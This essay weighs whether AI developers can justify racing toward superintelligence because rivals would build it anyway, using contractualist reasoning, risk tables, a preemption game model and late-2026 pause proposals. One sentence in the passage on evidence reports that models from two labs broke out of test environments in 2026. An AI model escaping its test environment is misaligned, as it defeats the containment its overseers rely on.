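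The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026) that six countries and ten companies had signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November. Neither the United States nor China signed. The signatories promised shared warnings about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines and no common limit on risk. A farmworker whose government signed may hear about an accident sooner, but he still has no vote on whether a company may run the risk.

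## Does it matter that someone else would build it?

A developer could tell the farmworker that even a vote would not protect him, because if one company stopped as a result, its rivals would carry on and he would be in as much danger as before. Anthropic goes further, claiming that he is safer if it develops frontier AI than if it doesn't.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the danger from AI depends on how carefully people train it, test it and guard it against misuse, so building it is not like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. Many companies and states can build it, and he thinks a careful company can make all of their models safer by publishing its safety techniques and putting pressure on its rivals. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices made them choose it. He says that after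 a few such messages, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice, and he calls this a "Race to the Top".

Amodei also worries about who would build AI if companies like his did not. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he wrote that not building it would deprive humanity of the benefits or hand the technology to "authoritarian powers". According to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), he says Anthropic showed restraint by holding back its Mythos model for four months and turning away Chinese-controlled firms.

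### A careful company joins the race

Amodei's argument can be put in ex ante contractualist terms, though he doesn't appeal to contractualism himself. In an example with invented figures, a careful company's rivals would create a 20% risk of catastrophe if it stayed out. If it joins them, it has a one-in-three chance of building superintelligence first, and its system would carry only a 14% risk. The total risk falls to 18% (⅓ × 14 + ⅔ × 20). Nobody's prospects get worse, so nobody has a complaint that the company should have stayed out.

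But a new competitor can also make everyone hurry. Amodei says a company has more influence on its rivals when it leads, but admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field". If the rush adds four percentage points to the risk from every system, the total risk becomes 22%. The last column of the table is for the woman with 40 years left, who would gain 20 more if AI succeeded.

| | Risk if the careful company is first | Risk if a rival is first | Total risk | Years she can expect |
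|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company stays out | – | 20% | 20% | 48.0 |
| It joins and changes nothing else | 14% | 20% | 18% | 49.2 |
| It joins and everyone hurries | 18% | 24% | 22% | 46.8 |
| Everyone hurries, but rivals copy some of its precautions | 18% | 21% | 20% | 48.0 |

At 22% risk, almost everyone has a complaint, except people so old or ill that getting the benefits sooner is worth two extra percentage points of risk to them. In the last row, the company's good influence only offsets the risk added by the rush it caused.

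Nobody can observe a world without Anthropic, but some evidence would help tell these cases apart. We could check whether rivals brought forward releases or cut testing after Anthropic released a strong model, and whether they kept the precautions they copied once those became expensive. We could also ask what Anthropic's researchers would otherwise have done, since the company speeds up AI development less if most of them would have worked for its rivals. Outsiders could check whether its systems are safer than its rivals' systems. Models from both OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments in 2026, though Amodei's September essay describes Anthropic's incidents as less severe.

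Amodei thinks Anthropic's record supports its strategy. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) disagrees in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He argues that by racing towards both superintelligence and better safety, Anthropic encourages its rivals to do the same, which is a bad trade-off if even the best safety work is far from good enough. He adds that a company can set a good example from second place. Amodei accepts in a footnote that this works to some extent, though less powerfully. A contractualist would therefore require Anthropic to show that leading is better for the people exposed than either following close behind or staying out.

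### If every company says it

Even if a careful company's reasoning is sound, contractualists judge the principle behind it as one that anyone may follow. Consider a principle that lets a developer continue whenever the others would continue without it. Suppose three equally careful companies are racing and together create a 20% risk of catastrophe. If one left, the risk would rise to 21%, because the other two would go just as fast and there would be one fewer safety team. If all three slowed down, the risk would fall to 5%.

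Each company can truthfully say that leaving would make people less safe. All three therefore follow the principle, and the risk stays at 20%. The woman can then expect 48 years. If all three slowed down, she could expect about 55, even if she lost two of the extra years to the delay. She can object to the principle without finding a mistake in any one company's reasoning, because the principle lets all three companies use each other as an excuse.

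One could reply that we also need principles for what to do when other people won't comply. If two of the companies would race regardless, a rule that made the third leave would raise the woman's risk from 20% to 21%, and she could reasonably reject that rule too.

A better principle would let a company continue only if the others refuse to slow down, and require it to slow down if they agree. Compared with the first principle, this would make people much safer if the others agree and leave them just as safe if the others refuse. Those who would die during the delay could still object, but they could make the same objection to any slowdown.

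This principle only helps if companies find out whether their rivals would agree. Eli Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) proposes pausing AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the offer is serious, and then trying very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. Developers would resume only if the talks failed and China's leaders seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as they could without losing. Amodei would keep building, though more slowly, while governments looked for an agreement. The two plans differ partly in who bears the burden of not knowing what China would do. Lifland's requires developers to make a real offer before they can use a rival's refusal as a reason to continue, while Amodei's exposes people to the danger before anyone knows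 whether China would refuse.

### A race that everyone expects to lose

A shared danger may not be enough to make competitors slow down. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, two racers compete for a prize that goes entirely to whoever deploys first. Let V be the value of the prize, I the cost of deploying, π the probability that the system is safe, and D the damage that a catastrophe would do to each racer. Then:

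- deploying first is worth πV − (1 − π)D − I;
- letting the rival deploy first is worth −(1 − π)D.

The damage from a catastrophe is the same in both lines, so it cancels out. Going first is better than going second whenever πV is greater than I, however large D is. Going first brings an expected gain only when πV is greater than I + (1 − π)D. When πV is between these two thresholds, the racers are in the "suicide region", where each deploys although it expects to lose by doing so.

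Suppose two developers are racing to deploy a system that has an 80% chance of being safe. The first to deploy pays 10 and wins a prize worth 100 if the system is safe, but if it isn't, both suffer damage of 1,000. Deploying first is then worth 80 − 200 − 10, or −130, while going second is worth −200. Each developer therefore tries to go first, although neither would lose anything if both held back. Greater damage wouldn't deter them, because it would lower the payoffs from going first and going second equally.

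The pressure grows if a racer thinks its own system is safer than its rival's. Going first is then worth an extra D multiplied by the difference in risk. For a racer who puts its own risk at 14% and its rival's at 20%, that is 60, so it would give up 10 to go first even if the prize were worthless. The more such a developer fears a catastrophe, the more reason it has to hurry. If both racers think their own system is safer, at least one of them is wrong.

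Amodei denies that his strategy is to get safe AI built before someone else builds a dangerous version. But his fear that authoritarian states will build it first gives him a motive to do that. Häggström doubts that Amodei can judge the matter impartially, and suspects that glory and ambition drive him more than money. Amodei may still be right about Anthropic, but people have good reason to want an outsider to check a company's belief that it is the safest.

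The model assumes, rather than shows, that a rival would deploy. The paper contrasts its result with earlier work by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, who consider players still deciding whether to race. In their model, a bad enough catastrophe can make mutual restraint stable. So a developer can't cite the suicide region as proof that it has no choice unless it first shows that it is too late to cooperate.

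The paper also considers changing the racers' incentives by requiring each developer to deposit a large sum with a regulator before deployment. The regulator would keep the money if the developer deployed without an independent safety certificate. Unlike ordinary damages, this penalty doesn't depend on anyone surviving a catastrophe to collect it. Removing the suicide region entirely would take a deposit of twice D, which nobody could afford, but a smaller deposit would still help.

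The racers could also agree to share the prize. With the figures above, if the loser were guaranteed about 49% of it, neither racer would gain by going first unless the prize was large enough to justify the danger to both. Inspections would let a leader slow down when its rival was years behind. But if inspections showed that the leader was about to deploy, the other racer might rush out an unsafe system, so the paper recommends combining them with a shared prize.

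### How a pause could backfire

Besides his case for speed, Bostrom gives 14 ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. They fall roughly into four groups:

- Development could go underground, or move to less scrupulous countries or to military programmes that the pause exempts. Countries could cheat on a treaty or come into conflict over accusations of cheating. Chips and algorithms could keep improving, so that AI leaps ahead when the pause ends.
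- If a pause comes too early, people may refuse to pause again when it would be useful. If nobody heeds the warnings and no disaster follows, the people who gave them may lose their credibility. A campaign could also turn some supporters violent, lead AI companies to close ranks and play down the risk, and make governments compete harder for the technology.
- Regulators could produce paperwork instead of safety, set up controls that push society towards totalitarianism, or never lift the pause.
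- A pause could cause a recession that makes people see the world as a fight over limited resources. It would also leave everyone exposed for longer to dangers that better AI might have reduced.

These are good reasons not to support just any pause, but a developer can't justify building by comparing it only with a botched pause. The people exposed can ask for the best achievable one. Developers also control some of the dangers on the list. A company that plays down the risk and lobbies against limits can hardly defend itself by saying that limits would provoke companies to do the same.

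Bostrom finds one kind of pause relatively attractive, in which the leading developer uses some of its lead to take extra precautions. Such a pause needs no new regulator and ends automatically when a competitor catches up. Its weakness is that leads are short, lasting a few months at most by his estimate.

### What a developer would still owe

Even if this defence succeeds, it justifies building only while others refuse to stop. The people exposed could still expect a developer to support binding limits, slow down if its rivals do, and be open about the danger. Events in November and December 2026 give some idea of how far two leading companies meet these expectations.

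On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling the delay very substantial, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company also paused the general release of new frontier models.

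Lifland's group estimates that the training delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, partly because the company's other research continues, though the group thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The estimate doesn't measure what six weeks of work on security and alignment might achieve. The delay rule's threshold is about 0.7 percentage points a year, so a three-day wait is worthwhile for an average person if it cuts the risk of catastrophe by just 0.006 points. The delay is therefore probably good for the people exposed, but it gives others little extra time to prepare.

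Another of Anthropic's measures could slow progress more. The company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself* (2026). Lifland expects that doing this throughout the period of fastest progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. Amodei wants the law to require every company to wait 60 to 90 days, which Lifland thinks would delay full automation by about two months.

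Anthropic does fairly well on support for binding limits. Amodei wants the government to have the power to block dangerous training as well as releases, and he opposes using a federal law to weaken companies' liability or to stop states from going further. Anthropic also does well on openness, since it has begun giving outside evaluators roughly the same access as its employees. These evaluators could help establish whether, as a commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered, the company had just finished one round of training and was presenting a natural gap as a pause. But a company that relies on the careful-entrant defence should publish its estimate of how much it speeds up its rivals, because the defence depends on that figure.

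Anthropic's readiness to stop is less clear. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. That promise doesn't depend on what its rivals do. If a pause would be undesirable even when everyone joined it, "someone else would build it" isn't his whole reason for building, and he has to defend the risk on its merits. But he wrote in September that an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical capabilities could "greatly reduce" the risk. If so, most people would gain from a delay of that length, and Anthropic owes them a clear promise to accept one if its rivals do.

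On the same day as Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that their safeguards worked before passing each limit (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Altman and Brockman say they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future, which they call "a commitment every frontier lab should be willing to make" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

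A shared limit on AI models requires a shared way to measure them. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Perplexity may be a poor guide to danger, because a model could gain dangerous abilities from better tools or later training without getting better at predicting text. That would be a reason to look for a better measure rather than give up on a limit.

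Anthropic's and OpenAI's proposals weaken a defence that each company could once have offered. If both say they would accept shared limits, neither can keep citing the other's refusal as its reason to race. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Altman and Elon Musk had already responded favourably to Amodei's September essay. Karpf doubts that the industry should police itself at all, and points out that the company asking everyone to slow down is the one winning.

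The companies can still point to China, whose models Amodei says are rarely more than 6 to 12 months behind. They can also say, as he does, that some kinds of coordination would be legally difficult without the government's help. But a company can state publicly what it would give up, and on what conditions, despite both obstacles. Until the leading developers do that, the farmworker can't tell whether someone else really would build it or whether each company is only waiting for the others to go first.
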